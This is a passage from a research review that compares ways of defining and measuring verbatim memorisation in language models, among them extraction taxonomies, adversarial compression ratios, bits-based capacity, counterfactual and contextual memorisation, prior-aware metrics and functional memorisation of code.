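Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested the taxonomy differently, by looking inside the models. Pythia models process text in a series of layers, each containing components called attention heads that calculate how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. For a passage of 64 tokens, the results from one head fill half of a 64-by-64 grid, which can be treated as a picture. A passage that repeats itself, for example, produces diagonal stripes, because each token draws heavily on its counterpart in the previous repetition.

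The researchers trained small convolutional networks, which are widely used to recognise images, to identify a passage's category from these pictures alone. They reasoned that if the categories corresponded to different processes in the model, a network should quickly learn to distinguish them. Each network saw only 4,000 examples of each category and then classified 2,000 new ones. Eight networks for each of three Pythia models, all tested at three points in their training, made 144,000 predictions per category.

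They scored the networks with F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the passages placed in a category that really belong to it. Recall, in its statistical sense, is the share of the category's members that the network finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The networks correctly identified 96,014 of the 144,000 recollection passages, so recall was 66.7%. They placed 153,012 passages in the category, so precision was 62.7% and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, was 64.7%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a network can't get a high score by putting nearly everything in one category. The researchers judged each taxonomy by its worst category, to avoid rewarding one that worked well for some passages and badly for others. Recollection had the lowest F1 of the old taxonomy's four categories (the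 fourth was text the model had not memorised), so the old taxonomy scored 64.7%.

They compared 54 taxonomies, built from rules about copies, templates, overlap and whether the passage was computer code. The best one had three categories. A passage is *not memorised* if it fails the usual extraction test. It is *guessed* if it passes and either follows one of the old templates or has a suffix that largely repeats its prefix. Any other passage that passes is *recalled*.

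The rule for overlap uses ROUGE, a family of scores from 0 to 1 for comparing two texts. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. ROUGE-3 is based on the runs of three words that the texts share. If either score is at least 0.5, the passage counts as guessed. With 32 words in each half, for example, ROUGE-L would reach 0.5 if 16 of them matched in order. One passage in the study lists software components, and each line repeats a long file path with a single word changed. It counts as recollected under the old rules because it occurs five times and contains no rising numbers. It counts as guessed under the new rules, which is surely right.

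The new taxonomy scored 89.0%. Because choosing among three categories is easier than choosing among four, the researchers also rescaled scores so that random guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100. The last column applies their formula to all four taxonomies in the table.

| Categories | F1 of the worst category | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Not memorised, recited, reconstructed, recollected | 64.7% | 53 |
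| Not memorised, at most 50 copies, code, other (the best with four) | 72.8% | 64 |
| Not memorised, reconstructed, other | 87.7% | 82 |
| Not memorised, guessed, recalled | 89.0% | 84 |

The third row shows that nearly all of the improvement came from ignoring the number of copies and merging recitation with recollection, and little came from the overlap rule. The overlap rule also covers only text that is predictable from the prefix itself. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the model correctly spells out a medical abbreviation in the prompt as "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase". A model could know that from many other documents, but the words aren't in the prefix, so the passage would count as recalled.

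### Can a model memorise what it has seen only a few times?

Dentan and colleagues concluded from the poor score for recollection that memorisation after a few exposures may be an illusion. Their networks frequently misclassified recollected passages, most often as reconstructed ones, and the two best taxonomies did not use the number of copies. In their view, recollection is not a separate form of memorisation, and the passages assigned to it belong with either the recited or the reconstructed ones. They also called duplication necessary for verbatim memorisation.

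Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The networks mistook recollected passages for recited ones only 9% of the time, and made the opposite mistake 17% of the time. When they put a passage from either category into one of these two, they chose correctly 84% of the time. So the pictures did differ, though the networks may have been responding to the kind of text rather than the number of copies. More importantly, even identical pictures wouldn't show how many exposures a model needs. The same process might produce a passage the model has seen twice and one it has seen 2,000 times.

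Huang and colleagues directly tested the effect of the number of exposures. They took a Pythia model saved partway through training and continued training it on the original data, with one new passage added to the first batch (the examples a model processes before each update to its weights). The passages came from articles, code and novels published after EleutherAI compiled The Pile, and the researchers checked that none shared more than 50 consecutive characters with it. Every ten steps for 200 steps, they prompted the model with extracts from the passage and recorded the longest stretch it continued correctly.

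With batches of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model never memorised more than about 12 of 224 tokens on average, with a spread of 3.7. It memorised about five when the researchers shuffled the tokens into nonsense. The experimental conditions favoured memorisation. The learning rate, which determines how much each batch changes the weights, was about twice that of the original training, and the batches were far smaller than the original 1,024 examples. Larger batches led to shorter memorised stretches. Huang and colleagues concluded that a Pythia model of this size or smaller was extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage after seeing it once.

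Huang and colleagues' count of copies supports the same conclusion. They found that 94% of the memorised sequences occurred at least once in every five million examples, or about twenty times in the whole training set. Yet Prashanth and colleagues classed 12.5% of the same model's memorised passages as recollection, a category for passages with no more than five copies. The two studies used different samples, and they also counted copies differently. Huang and colleagues searched for strings of 16 tokens and Prashanth and colleagues for strings of 32, and a shorter string is more likely to turn up in a slightly altered copy. Many recollected passages probably have near-copies in the data that the longer search missed.

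This is strong evidence against memorisation from a single exposure in these models, but weaker evidence against recollection as a whole. Recollection includes passages that occur up to five times, and the experiment tested only 16 passages, with a single exposure. Other experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that better models need fewer exposures, since a model with 2.8 billion parameters memorised longer stretches after 20 exposures than one with 160 million did after 40. A much larger model might need only a few. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) also cites a finding by Duan and colleagues that complex sequences seen only once can leave a latent trace, which slight changes to the model's weights can reveal.

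The newest evidence suggests that models retain rare, recollected passages differently from common, recited ones. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined copies of Pythia models saved throughout training. They calculated whether learning from other text would push each model towards or away from reproducing a given passage. Other text pushed the models away from recited passages, so they kept losing these passages and needed further copies to restore them. It had almost no effect on recollected passages on average, and what the models had learned of them survived without repetition. The study used only 32 passages of each kind and simulated the training steps instead of following the real ones. It also counted only exact copies, so it can't rule out that the data contained passages very similar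 to the recollected ones.

Eichin and colleagues also found that between 10% and 20% of the passages they drew from the list of memorised passages failed when they repeated the extraction test. Usually only a few tokens were different, which the researchers attributed to small numerical differences between computers. Both taxonomies are built on this list, and such differences can move a passage in or out of it, though they are unlikely to change the broad proportions.

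Another difficulty with sorting whole passages is that a model may have guessed a good deal of a passage classed as recalled. Huang and colleagues trained a small model on data that included new passages, and a second model on the same data without them. The second model correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the passages that the first had memorised. In another test, they replaced the model's internal representation of parts of the prefix with material from an unrelated text. Some of the memorised tokens changed, but others, such as a closing bracket that depended only on the opening one, did not.

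### Mechanisms and harms

The two taxonomies treat the four test strings as follows, supposing that the model completes each of them exactly.

| Test string | Prashanth and colleagues | Dentan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers counting upwards | Reconstructed | Guessed |
| Open-source licence | Recited | Recalled |
| Telephone number seen once | Recollected | Recalled |
| Chorus of a popular song | Recited | Recalled, or guessed if its lines repeat |

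Both handle the counting numbers correctly, which is a real advance in determining whether a model stored a passage. The division into guessed and recalled is more useful for this purpose because it separates predictable text from the rest without relying on a count of copies. But it can misclassify the chorus. If a line in the prefix recurs in the suffix, the model only needs to copy it, so the passage counts as guessed even if the model has memorised the whole song.

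Neither taxonomy separates the harmless licence from the chorus, because both are memorised by the same mechanism and differ in who owns the words. Licences are also common among texts memorised outside the Pythia family, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports many among the documents that OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, completed exactly. Any category based on heavy copying will therefore include much harmless text alongside popular works still in copyright.

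Prashanth and colleagues suggested that researchers interested in intellectual property might concentrate on recitation, though some rare passages could matter too, and that those interested in privacy might concentrate on recollection. They did not claim to have sorted passages by harm. Their suggestion is sensible advice on where to look first, but as a definition of harmful memorisation it would have the same weakness as k-eidetic memorisation, which also relies on rarity. The recollected gospel verses contain no secrets, while a private telephone number in the signature of six forum posts would count as recited, like the publisher's address in New Zealand.

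## Defining memorisation by compression (2024–2025)

Both taxonomies sort passages that a model completes exactly, so they share the extraction test's mistakes. In 2024 and 2025, two research groups proposed measuring stored information instead. A model that has stored a passage compresses it, in the sense that someone with the model should need less extra information to recover the passage than someone without the model.

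### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a training passage as memorised if some prompt shorter than the passage makes the model produce it. For a model M and a passage y, the adversarial compression ratio is

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where |y| is the number of tokens in the passage and x* is the shortest prompt that makes M produce exactly y under greedy decoding. The prompt can be gibberish. The passage counts as memorised if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 1.

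In one example, the four-token prompt "urgesTOBE quote!" produces the 12-token line "To be or not to be, that is the question". The ratio is 12/4 = 3, so the line counts as memorised. If the shortest prompt had 15 tokens, the ratio would be 0.8 and the line would not count. Asking a model to repeat a sentence can't pass this test, because the request contains the whole sentence plus an instruction. The definition therefore solves a problem that Carlini and colleagues avoided in 2020 by using only short prompts.

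Nobody can try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^18 prompts of four tokens. The researchers instead borrowed a search method from work on jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its rules. The search starts with five random tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the target passage more probable. It then starts again with one token fewer if it found a prompt that works, or five more if it didn't. It may miss a shorter prompt, so the resulting ratio is a lower limit. The search took between a few minutes and about ten hours per passage.

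### Quotations and unseen text

The researchers tested the definition on Pythia models, including one with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Text | Average ratio | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 100 famous quotations | 1.17 | 47% |
| The same quotations, reworded by ChatGPT | 0.68 | 11% |
| 100 strings of random tokens | always at most 1 | 0% |
| News sentences published after training | always at most 1 | 0% |

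Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data fell between the quotations and the unseen news. The researchers concluded that the method was robust against false positives, because they had never seen it compress text from outside the training data.

Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The random strings were almost certain not to count as memorised, because there are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as shorter prompts. Most strings therefore can't have a shorter prompt that produces them, whatever the model has learned. The reworded quotations are more informative. The model had probably never seen most of them in that wording, yet 11% counted as memorised. Some may have stayed close to the originals, but the result still suggests that a ratio just above 1 is weak evidence of memorisation.

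### Models that had been made to "forget"

Schwarzschild and colleagues mainly wanted a test for memorisation that a model's owner could not easily evade. Under the standard test, an owner can make a model appear not to have memorised a text by telling it to refuse, without removing anything from its weights. The researchers called this the illusion of compliance and looked for it in three cases.

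In the simplest case, they instructed Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotations. It refused when asked for one, but a new search found a few extra tokens that made it recite the quotation. The average compression ratios for five quotations were 6.54 and 4.74, one with the instruction and the other without (the paper is inconsistent about which is which), and every quotation's ratio stayed above 1. This is the right result, because the instruction had not changed the model's weights.

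They also trained Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to unlearn 5% of them. After 16 unlearning steps, the model could not complete any of those answers exactly, but a considerable share were still compressible. The third case was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. It still answered questions about the books in Russian, and almost as much of the Harry Potter text was compressible as before.

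The Harry Potter comparison is fairly strong evidence, because the researchers applied the same search to the same text before and after the unlearning. The Phi-1.5 result is harder to interpret without knowing how many of the answers would be compressible in a model that had never seen them. *Obliviate* (2025) presents a later method for removing memorised text and also uses the ratio to check its results.

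### Evidence for courts, and the grey area

The researchers designed the ratio with copyright disputes in mind. Counting tokens is easy to explain to a judge. Counterfactual memorisation takes too much computation to measure for a court case, and proving that a text was in the training data usually requires the company's cooperation. They rejected perplexity because a model's owner could change it by rescaling the model's probabilities, without changing what the model writes under greedy decoding.

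They left the threshold for courts and regulators to decide. One option is to require that the model compress a passage better than an ordinary file-compression program does, and far fewer passages pass that test. *Rethinking LLM memorization* (Schwarzschild, 2024), a plain-language article, added that the ratio could not decide a case without other evidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) reports that actual and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing a different memorisation study, and warns that a finding of memorisation does not show that a model's output could replace the original on the market.

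The focus on copyright also explains how the researchers treated counting sequences. The prompt "count from 1 to 1000" has a few tokens and produces a couple of thousand, so the ratio is in the hundreds. They called such prompts a grey area, outside the scope of a paper about creative works. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, object that the compression definition risks mistaking learning for memorisation, and propose comparing the model with what it could have learned from all the other passages. Their objection is right, and a higher threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the counting sequence scores far higher than the line from *Hamlet*.

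### A remark made after the model was trained

Cooper and colleagues raised the main objection in 2026. They ran the search on Llama 2 13B with two quotes from athletes. The hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" was very probably in the training data. The basketball player Jalen Brunson made the other remark, about worst-case scenarios, during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained.

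| Saying | Tokens in the saying | Tokens in the prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gretzky | 17 | 14 | 1.21 |
| Brunson | 23 | 22 | 1.05 |

Both count as memorised under the compression definition, though the model can't have memorised Brunson's remark. Finding a shorter prompt is therefore not enough to prove memorisation. There was also a gap in the original checks, which Schwarzschild and colleagues ran only on Pythia models and not on the Llama and Phi models in their case studies.

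The counterexample has limits. Cooper and colleagues relaxed the rule for success because the published code often accepted prompts that then failed to reproduce the saying. They required a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9 per token. Brunson's remark is 23 tokens long, so this guarantees only about a 9% chance (0.9^23) of sampling all of it. The prompt also contained about ten words of the remark, whereas Gretzky's prompt reused none of his words. Cooper and colleagues suggest a penalty for such overlap, and a little over a tenth of a token per reused word would bring the ratio below 1.

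The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. A single ratio of 1.05 is also not a reason to doubt a ratio of 3 or 6, or the comparison of one model before and after unlearning. Researchers would need matched controls, run on the same model, to interpret a ratio near 1.

Counting tokens can mislead, because a prompt can be shorter than a passage and still contain more information. Each token in a prompt can be any of the 32,000 in Llama 2's vocabulary, so it can contain up to 15 bits, and 22 tokens can contain up to 330. If a good model needs about 4 bits to predict each token of ordinary English, a 23-token passage contains only about 92.

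### Unintended memorisation in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measure memorisation and generalisation in bits. They want to avoid counting text as memorised if a model can work it out for itself, such as the value of 2^100.

Their definition compares the trained model with a reference that represents general knowledge of the kind of data in question. Let H(X) be the number of bits needed to describe the data X, and H(X | A) the number still needed by someone who already has A. Then

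total memorisation = H(X) − H(X | trained model)

unintended memorisation = H(X | reference) − H(X | reference and trained model)

generalisation = total memorisation − unintended memorisation

In practice, the reference is another language model. A model that gives a passage probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so for a single passage x the researchers calculate

unintended memorisation of x = max(0, log₂ p_trained(x) − log₂ p_reference(x))

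Suppose the passage is a random seven-digit telephone number. A reference model that knows only the format gives it a probability of one in ten million, or 23.3 bits. If the trained model gives it a probability of one in eight, or 3 bits, the unintended memorisation is the difference, 20.3 bits. If the passage is instead the value of 2^100 and both models can calculate it, each needs almost no bits, so the difference is close to zero.

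Morris and colleagues use "unintended" for information about a particular dataset rather than about the process that generated it, whereas *The Secret Sharer* used the word for retaining data irrelevant to the task. Their calculation does not depend on the developer's intentions or on the effects on anyone.

### How much a model can hold

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on text with no general patterns to learn. They drew every token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each 64-token sequence carried 704. Knowing one sequence doesn't help to predict another, so if a model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the reduction must come from information it has stored about that sequence.

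They trained small models with GPT-2's design on larger and larger sets of these sequences. The number of bits stored rose with the size of the set and then levelled off. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 complete sequences. The paper's headline figure for capacity is 3.6 bits per parameter. Across model sizes, the average was about 3.5 when each parameter was stored in 16 bits and 3.8 when it was stored in 32.

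Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string test and found 3.95 bits per parameter at 32-bit precision, close to the original 3.83. Other kinds of data give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier researchers tuned their training too little, and that the number of facts a model can store grows exponentially with its width. But their parameter count leaves out the table that represents the vocabulary, which grew with the number of facts. When they included it, capacity levelled off between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. The figure of 3.6 is therefore repeatable for one kind of data and model, but doesn't apply to all of them.

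### When the data exceed capacity

On real text, a model can also save bits by learning general patterns. Morris and colleagues trained models on deduplicated web text. As they added data, unintended memorisation rose until the models were full, then fell. Performance on unseen text got worse as the amount of data approached the models' capacity and improved rapidly beyond it. They suggest that a model with no room left for individual passages has to store what the passages have in common, and so begins to generalise.

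Extraction rates also fell as the training set grew. Models trained on small sets completed every training passage from a 32-token prefix, but with large sets the rate fell to almost exactly that for unseen passages. The researchers concluded that generalisation explained all the remaining successes. Cooper and colleagues consider this too strong, because the unseen passages may have included near-copies of training text. Rare cases are also easy to miss in an average, since twenty memorised passages in a set of 65,536 would raise the extraction rate by only 0.03 percentage points.

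Morris and colleagues found such cases themselves. They trained a model with 20 million parameters on 65,536 sequences of mostly English text, which was more than it had the capacity to memorise. The sequences it memorised most contained very rare tokens, and 17 of the top 20 included Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model reproduced one Japanese sequence in full when given a single token.

### Can a total in bits identify harmful passages?

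A model's total capacity does not show which passages it has stored. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. That is too little to store most of the data word for word, but enough to store many whole books if the model stored little else. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, also point out in a discussion of copyright that models compress some training data much more faithfully than the rest.

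Scores for individual passages are more useful, but they measure storage and not harm. Among the twenty passages with the rarest words that Morris and colleagues list, the highest score belongs to a Japanese description of a hostel. A private telephone number can score at most about 23 bits, while a long licence could score hundreds. Applied to the four test strings, the two definitions give these results:

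| Test string | Compression ratio | Unintended memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers counting upwards | Memorised, though the researchers call it a grey area | Near zero, because the reference predicts them too |
| Open-source licence | Memorised | High, unless the reference has also stored it |
| Telephone number seen once | Probably not memorised: few tokens to compress | Low; at most about 23 bits |
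| Chorus of a popular song | Probably memorised | High, unless the reference has also stored it |

The results for the licence and the chorus depend on which reference model is used. For real text, Morris and colleagues used models trained on a larger collection that included the trained model's data. Such a reference model may also have stored popular texts. Like the comparison with GPT-2, it could therefore remove copied songs from the count along with harmless licences.

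Measuring memorisation in bits is most useful when someone has already decided which passages are sensitive. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, among the examples they used to fine-tune a small model. After three passes over the data, the model had stored an average of 4.5 bits of identifiers that appeared once, 18.9 bits of those that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of those that appeared 16 times. Storing 23.8 bits leaves 2.6 bits unknown, which corresponds to about a one in six chance of producing the identifier when asked for it. Tan and colleagues caution that their figures describe what the model stores, not what a particular attacker could extract.

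## Measuring what the model would have produced without the passage (2021–2026)

Morris and colleagues subtract what a reference model can predict, so their measure misses any passage that the reference model has also stored. A better reference would be a model trained in the same way on the same data, but without the passage in question. If the original model did better on the passage than this reference, it could only be because the original had seen the passage. Two definitions use this comparison, and a third is meant to give similar results without training new models.

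The bakery sentence from the first section can illustrate all three. A model trained on data containing "Deliveries for the bakery go to the blue door behind the chapel" was given the first five words and assigned the other seven a combined probability of about 0.044. Suppose a developer trains a second model on the same data without this sentence, and records each model's loss on the seven words after every pass over the data. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means the model predicts the words better. The figures are invented.

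| Pass over the data | Loss when the data include the sentence | Loss when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 2.50 |

The second model improves until the third pass because it is learning English. After that it gets worse because it has begun to overfit to the sentences it does see.

### Counterfactual memorisation

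Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wanted to separate the memorisation of rare details from familiarity with common text. Psychologists distinguish semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, from episodic memory, which holds particular events. The researchers thought that a language model should have the semantic kind and avoid the episodic kind. They adapted a formula that Feldman had proposed for classifiers:

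mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

They measured performance by accuracy per token, which is the share of tokens in the text that the model ranks first when given the true text before each one. In the bakery example, the first model gets all seven words right. The second might get only "to", "door" and both instances of "the", so the sentence would score 7/7 − 4/7, or 0.43.

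Two training runs on identical data also differ by chance, so a single pair of models gives a very noisy answer. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three collections of news, web pages and Wikipedia articles. Each collection had about two million documents, and each model had 112 million parameters and was trained on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models were therefore trained on any given document and 300 were not, so the same 400 models could score every document in a collection. Even separate groups of 96 models ranked the documents in nearly the same order. *TRAP* (2026) describes a version that takes much less compute, with only two models trained on complementary halves of the data. Its results are right on average but noisy for any single passage.

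These are some of the scores from the news collection:

| Document | Score |
|---|---|
| A report on job discrimination, entirely in capital letters | 0.65 |
| A text that mixes English and Arabic | 0.58 |
| A recipe for pork and noodle soup | 0.58 |
| A news story about a suspended pupil in Texas | 0.28 |
| A notice about new share options, from a much-used template | 0.04 |

The notice scored low because models that hadn't seen it had seen others like it. Some very difficult documents also scored low, because even the models that trained on them failed to learn them. A high score means that a document was unusual and the models learned something from it that they could not have learned elsewhere. The soup recipe shows that such a document can be harmless.

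The scores depend heavily on how the models are trained. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs for 60 passes over the data, although the models began to overfit at around the fifth. On the news collection, average accuracy was 47.6% for training documents and 31.1% for unseen ones. An ordinary document should therefore score about 0.16, and 85% of the documents never scored above 0.2. Models that see each document only once or twice would probably have much lower scores.

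### Contextual memorisation

Ghosh and colleagues published their definition in July 2025 and revised it in October 2026. They thought a measure of memorisation should make more allowance for what a model can learn from other text. They imagined an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words, so their recital depends less on memorisation.

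For a string s, they take the lowest loss that a model ever reaches without s in its training data, and use this as the threshold:

contextual memorisation of s after pass e = (lowest loss without s − loss with s after pass e) / lowest loss without s

The score is zero until the loss with s drops below the threshold. Counterfactual memorisation can be written in the same form, but it compares the two losses after the same pass.

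In the bakery example, counterfactual memorisation begins at the second pass, when the loss is 2.30 with the sentence in the data and 2.50 without it. Contextual memorisation begins at the third pass, when the loss with the sentence drops to 1.50. It does not begin earlier because the model would have reached 2.00 at the third pass without the sentence, and 2.30 is still above that. After the fifth pass, the counterfactual score is (2.50 − 0.45)/2.50 = 0.82 and the contextual score is (2.00 − 0.45)/2.00 = 0.78.

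Contextual memorisation is always at least as strict, because the lowest loss over all passes can't be higher than the loss after any particular pass. It therefore never begins earlier or scores higher. While the model without s is still improving, the contextual threshold is the lower of the two, because it includes the model's later progress. After the last pass, the thresholds differ only if the model without s had a lower loss after an earlier pass. Large models that see most of their data once usually keep improving on unseen text, so the two thresholds would nearly coincide by the end of their training.

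Ghosh and colleagues tested the definitions on artificial languages, in which a small set of rules generates every string of digits or letters, so that they could control how often each string occurred. They trained the open model Mistral-7B on three strings of different frequency. A simple test counts a string as memorised once its loss falls below 0.2. By that test, the model memorised the most frequent string at pass 6, the next at pass 10 and the rarest at pass 12. By the counterfactual and contextual measures, it memorised the rarest string first and the most frequent last.

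The reversal happened because frequent strings use the same rules as many other strings. A model can learn those rules without seeing a particular frequent string, so its loss on that string has further to fall before memorisation begins. In a second language, two of the strings tied under the counterfactual measure, so the exact reversal does not always occur. The measures also gave different starting points for memorisation in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali text. With larger training sets, more strings passed the simple test, but contextual memorisation fell because the models became better at predicting strings they had not seen.

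Measuring contextual memorisation takes a lot of compute, since each string needs its own training run. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this in their artificial languages by using the loss on an unseen string of similar frequency. They acknowledge that strings of the same frequency can differ in difficulty, which is likely to be a bigger problem in natural language.

### How many earlier findings survive?

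In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues re-examined 10,000 strings that a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters had apparently memorised. Retraining Pythia without each string was impractical, so they used OLMo-1B, a model of similar size trained on a different dataset, Dolma. OLMo-1B predicted 52.39% of the strings with at least 90% accuracy, and did at least as well as Pythia on 38.52%. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that most of the strings were predictable from context and not contextually memorised.

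This conclusion is too strong. By their own rule, a string is predictable if OLMo-1B does at least as well on it as Pythia, and only 38.52% of the strings meet that condition. OLMo-1B may also have stored many of these. Its perfect scores include a passage from the Bible and the checksum of a common piece of web software. The checksum is a long, random-looking code that no model could work out from the surrounding text, so both training collections must have contained it. The comparison has the same flaw as the one with GPT-2, so 38.52% is better understood as the share of strings that are either predictable or widely copied.

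The examples also include counting sequences, lists of dates and repeated filler text, which really are predictable. Ghosh and colleagues say that none of the strings they inspected contains sensitive personal information. One of these strings is a software licence notice that includes its author's name and email address, which are personal information even if the author chose to publish them.

### Prior-aware memorisation

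Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization in Large Language Models*, avoid retraining altogether. They ask whether a suffix is likely only after its own prefix or likely after many others too. For a prefix p and a suffix s, Bayes' rule states that

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

Here P(s | p) is the probability of the suffix after its own prefix, and P(s) is its average probability after all kinds of prefixes. P(s | p) can be high because P(s) is high, which means that the suffix is common everywhere. A model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because that name is a common placeholder. Or it can be high because the suffix is closely tied to this prefix, which makes P(p | s) / P(p) large. The researchers count only this as memorisation. Dividing both sides by P(s) isolates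 it:

P(s | p) / P(s) = P(p | s) / P(p)

A passage is prior-aware memorised if P(s | p) is above a threshold m and the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) is above a threshold n. The first condition excludes passages the model is unlikely to produce at all.

Nobody can average over every possible prefix, so the researchers draw c prefixes at random from the training data, q₁ to q_c, and calculate

estimate of P(s) = (1/c) × Σ P(s | qᵢ)

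They used 5,000 prefixes. Suppose the end of the bakery sentence has an average probability of one in ten million after random prefixes. Its ratio is then 0.044 / 0.0000001 = 440,000, so the ending is closely tied to the beginning of the sentence. A name with the same probability of 0.044 after its own prefix, but an average of 0.01 after random ones, has a ratio of only 4.4.

The estimate is correct on average, and the researchers prove that its variance is at most 1/(4c), so with 5,000 prefixes the standard error is at most 0.007. This bound is useful for common suffixes but not for rare ones, since 0.007 is about 70,000 times the average probability in the bakery example. If a suffix is likely after only one prefix in 50,000, a sample of 5,000 will miss all such prefixes about 90% of the time, which makes the ratio too high.

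### Do most memorised passages fail the test?

Tiwari and colleagues applied the test to Meta's Llama and OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters. Between 55% and 90% of the passages that earlier measures would label as memorised failed the test. The failure rate was highest for suffixes that were four-token names of people, places or organisations. Many of these names were famous, so unsurprisingly the models could produce them after other prefixes.

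The researchers also tested 1,000 passages from a public data-extraction contest, each with a fifty-token suffix and each occurring only once in The Pile. More surprisingly, about 40% of those that the models were likely to reproduce also failed. But "once" refers to the exact combination of prefix and suffix, so the suffix might occur elsewhere after a different prefix or with small changes. A disclaimer that appears on many websites could fail the test even if the models had stored every word. Failing therefore doesn't prove that a model could have written the passage without seeing it.

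The results depend on the thresholds. For fifty-token suffixes, m was 0.0001, so a suffix that the model would produce once in 10,000 attempts could count as memorised under the earlier measure. The researchers set n by averaging the ratio over stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". The second half of such a phrase is far more likely after the first half than after a random prefix, so n could be very high. They recalculated n for each model, but n does not guarantee any particular rate of false positives.

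They also varied n from zero to twice its normal value. The number of four-token names that counted as memorised stayed stable until n fell by more than half. For fifty-token suffixes, the number was between 4 and 29 across the OPT models and thresholds. When n is zero, every passage that meets the first condition should count as memorised, so the results for long suffixes in these models seem to depend on a few dozen passages at most.

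Some of the published scores are difficult to interpret. For example, the phrase "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" has a ratio of 3.0. To meet the first condition, a name needed a probability of at least 0.01. If this name met it, the model would also have to produce the name after a random prefix at least once in 300 times. The name of a Watergate prosecutor can't appear that often. Either the phrase failed the first condition or the researchers rescaled the ratio in a way they do not explain.

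To check the measure against counterfactual memorisation, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text. They selected 50 pairs of prefixes and suffixes and, for each pair, trained a separate model without it. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, which is encouraging but leaves about half the variation unexplained. Part of the agreement is built in, because both scores subtract something from the same number, the logarithm of P(s | p) in the original model. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and recommend the measure for ranking passages, not as an exact substitute for counterfactual memorisation.

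The test applies only to base models, which have finished their main training but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Instruction training changes which kinds of text are likely under the model, so random prefixes from the original data would no longer give a fair average.

Its most serious weakness is that it doesn't account for text that is predictable from its own prefix. The numbers from 7,326 to 7,350 are almost certain to follow the numbers from 7,301 to 7,325 and very unlikely to follow a random paragraph, so the ratio is high even though any competent model could continue the sequence. The measure works for suffixes that are common everywhere, like famous names, but not for the counting sequences that started the dispute.

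### Computer code that does the same thing

Code makes it harder still to distinguish memorisation from skill, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, call a function (a self-contained piece of a program) functionally memorised if it meets three conditions:

1. The model's version behaves like the original.
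2. The two versions have little text in common.
3. A reference model that has not trained on the function does not write an equivalent one.

They gave each model the opening of a function and had an AI coding agent run the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs. They counted the two as equivalent if at least 80% of the results matched. In one case, the original contained fixed values for certain cities. The trained model's program was completely reorganised but contained the same values, and it matched the original on 80% of the inputs. The reference model's version matched on none.

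The main experiments used OLMo-3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The target was a version that had completed a later stage of training on selected data, and the reference was a version saved before that stage. On one set of Python functions, the target reproduced 1.6% nearly word for word and the reference reproduced 1.2%. The target reproduced only 0.5% that the reference did not, so counting all of the target's near copies as newly memorised would be wrong for about two thirds of them. On other code, the reference reproduced up to 4.3% of functions nearly word for word and wrote equivalents of up to 6.3%.

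Across all models and programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions were functionally memorised. For OLMo-3-32B, comparing the text would have missed 92.2% of the functions that the agent identified by running them. The researchers selected functions with distinctive logic, so these rates don't apply to code in general.

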